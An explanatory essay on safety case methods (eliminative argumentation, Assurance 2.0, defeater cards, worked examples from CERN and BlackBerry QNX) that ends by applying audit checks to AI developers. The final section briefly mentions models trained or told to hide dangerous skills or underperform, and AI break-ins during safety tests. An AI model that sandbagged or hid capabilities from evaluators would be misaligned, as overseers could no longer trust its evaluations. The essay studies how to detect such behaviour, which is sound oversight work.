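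Eliminative argumentation makes doubts the main content of the safety case. The author tries to list every reason why a claim could be false and then shows why each does not apply. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt", which increases as the author eliminates doubts. The method's weakness is that a short list of doubts that is fully answered can look better than a long one with a few doubts remaining, although the long one probably reflects a better search.

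Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method keeps the positive argument but requires a thorough search for defeaters, which they compare to the search for hazards in the system itself. One way to search is to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. An engineer who has to argue that a pump is dangerous will look for complaints and failed tests that a colleague arguing for its safety has no reason to mention.

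Assurance 2.0 also requires each step of reasoning to be as close to a proof as possible. An author who argues from a list of hazards must therefore support the claim that the list is complete, as the FDA asks pump manufacturers to do. If there is no support yet, a placeholder stays in the argument as a reminder that something is missing.

To judge a piece of evidence e for a claim c, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

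(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The score is near 0 when the evidence is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. In the earlier example of a form completed for 98% of safe systems, completion scores 0.04 if the form is also completed for 90% of unsafe systems, and 0.81 if it is completed for only 10% of them.

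Templates can include a search for defeaters, which are doubts about the safety argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops where the templates' developers looked for defeaters. They expected the argument to gain new claims and evidence as they dealt with them. The paper notes that engineers often consider such doubts without writing them down.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, whose group produced the 2025 taxonomy, have since designed a form for recording defeaters. The "defeater card", presented in *Defeater Cards* (2026), has fields for what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it. It also records whether the doubt is open, mitigated or a remaining risk. The group based the fields on 46 papers and its own experience, and has published example cards, but has not yet studied how engineers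 use them.

### One claim and two doubts

A single particle beam in CERN's Large Hadron Collider carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a protection system has to remove an unstable beam before it damages the machine. Viger, Joyce and colleagues wrote an eliminative argument for this system in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*. One claim in the argument is that the interlock takes less than 100 microseconds to pass on the signal that the beam no longer has permission to run.

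One doubt was that damage to the signal loop could block the message to remove the beam. The documents showed that the system has backup loops and that a damaged line carries no signal. The equipment that removes the beam acts when the signal stops, so a break in the line triggers the safe response and the doubt is answered.

A reader could also doubt the claim of less than 100 microseconds, because the same paper elsewhere gives 20 to 120 microseconds for the interlock to receive, process and redirect a signal. The two figures may cover different steps, but if they cover the same ones, the claim is false as written.

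Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, every claim that depends on the false one then loses its support, up to the top of the argument. The author has to correct the figure and work out the consequences. Detecting a problem takes up to 80 microseconds and removing the beam up to 178, so with 120 for the interlock the total is 378, within the system's limit of 400. The top claim would still hold, but with a smaller margin than readers had thought.

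### Do these methods find more problems?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the software company BlackBerry QNX. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company wrote six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe and then tried to eliminate their arguments. This uncovered more than twenty problems the company had missed. Thirteen took so long to fix that the company had to ask the certification body for a concession and submit a plan for each.

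The company required programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check with every change they submitted for review. Programmers said they followed the rule when asked, and a random audit supported this. But when asked whether they could think of a time when someone had not followed it, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising the code. They had worried about this for some time but had not had an occasion to mention it.

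Other doubts concerned the product's tests. Engineers could not rule out that the faults they injected into the software differed from the random errors that occur in use, so the company began making the tests more realistic.

This is a company's account of its own success, without a comparison group. A new team or a fresh look at an old product might also have found some of the problems. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the examples he describes, but they had missed them in six attempts, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

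The collider study is less informative about whether the method is better. It produced 105 defeaters, including ten that the public documents did not cover in detail and that CERN's experts confirmed as relevant. The researchers calculated that they had identified 94% of the relevant defeaters, but they counted a defeater as missed only if the experts added or reclassified it after seeing the researchers' argument. A defeater that everyone overlooked would not lower the figure. Nobody tried another method on the same documents, and some of the researchers work for a company that specializes in assurance cases.

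Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defense system could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved partly credited the finding to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe. That supports using outside reviewers, with or without a formal list of defeaters.

Language models can produce doubts about a safety case quickly. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), models generated 171 defeaters, or possible doubts, for two industrial cases. The developers confirmed a quarter of them, about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors, but engineers also had to read the other 128. More recent models may do better.

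Counting good defeaters is harder than it sounds. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two experts had scored the parts of these defeaters from 0 to 2. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest was for the reasons given for doubts about a car's cruise control. The experts gave the same score to 42 of these 75 reasons, but both gave most of them the top score, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. Kappa tends to be low in such cases even when raters often agree. Even so, a company's count of "50 high-quality defeaters" may reflect the personal judgment of whoever scored them. Rohlinger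 and colleagues trained software to score defeaters more consistently, but it learned from scores on which the experts agreed, so it can also repeat their shared mistakes.

### Hindsight and more boxes to tick

Rae and Alexander warn that the forms of probative blindness they describe are visible only in hindsight and are "not a spotter's guide". This is a serious objection to any check that requires knowing whether the system is dangerous.

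Some checks work without waiting for an accident. Someone who plants a flaw in a safety case knows what reviewers should find, so they can see immediately if the reviewers miss it. A log that shows three failed tests before a success is suspicious whether or not an accident follows. These checks reveal weaknesses in how people look for danger, but finding out whether a particular system is dangerous still takes engineering work.

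Any check can also become a form to fill in. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify serious doubts and include easy ones to make an argument look strong. If a regulator requires ten defeaters per claim, safety case authors will supply ten that they can already answer. Some defeaters that Gohar and colleagues found in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work."

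A careful form can have gaps too. The form's own example card describes a drone that may miss an obstacle because its sensors disagree when an object is partly hidden or the radar picture is cluttered. The main remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter. The card helpfully puts the problem and the remedy on the same page, marks the doubt as open and states that the drone may still miss other aircraft. A reader can see the mismatch, but only by thinking about the contents.

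The best protection is to use checks whose results the author cannot write. A company can fill in its own list of doubts or record of changes however it likes. It has much less control over the results when another team redoes a randomly chosen sample, or when reviewers look for planted flaws without knowing where they are. These checks take a lot of work, so they suit a few safety cases a year, which the simpler lists and records can help select. They can also become less effective over time, for example if the same firm plants the same kinds of flaws every year and reviewers learn to find only those.

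### Using the checks on AI

Barrett and colleagues propose that an AI developer's own team look for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who did not work on the safety case, and then by outsiders. Their checklist includes whether the team has looked for evidence against its claim. They also note that surveyed experts feared safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside review. They leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

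AI developers can plant a flaw in the model as well as in the document. They can train a model to hide a dangerous skill and see whether the evaluators discover it. OpenAI did something similar when it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform. A deliberately altered model may be easier or harder to catch than one that underperforms on its own, so the detection rate from such a test does not directly apply to the second kind.

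The 2026 break-ins by AI models during safety tests are obvious incidents to start with. Outsiders can compare published documents and known incidents without a company's help, but the other checks in the table require access that companies or regulators would have to grant.

| Check | Use on an AI safety case or framework | Who needs what access |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers | Compare threat descriptions, thresholds and limits across companies and models | Anyone, for published documents; a regulator, for confidential ones |
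| Open hazards | List unresolved risks at release and ratings changed shortly before | An auditor, with the dated risk register |
| Record of changes | Trace each safeguard, limit or delay to the test that prompted it | An auditor or board committee, with drafts and release records |
| Criteria before results | Compare dated thresholds with a log of every test run | A regulator or auditor who received the thresholds before testing |
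| Redone sample | Repeat randomly chosen capability tests with different tools | Outside evaluators, with a version of the model that does not refuse and permission to fine-tune it |
| Planted flaws | Alter copies of the safety case, or train a model to hide a skill | Someone independent of the reviewers, with editable copies and, for the model, the developer's help |
| Later incidents | Match incidents and near misses to the risks and controls listed beforehand | A regulator or researcher, with incident reports and the version then in force |
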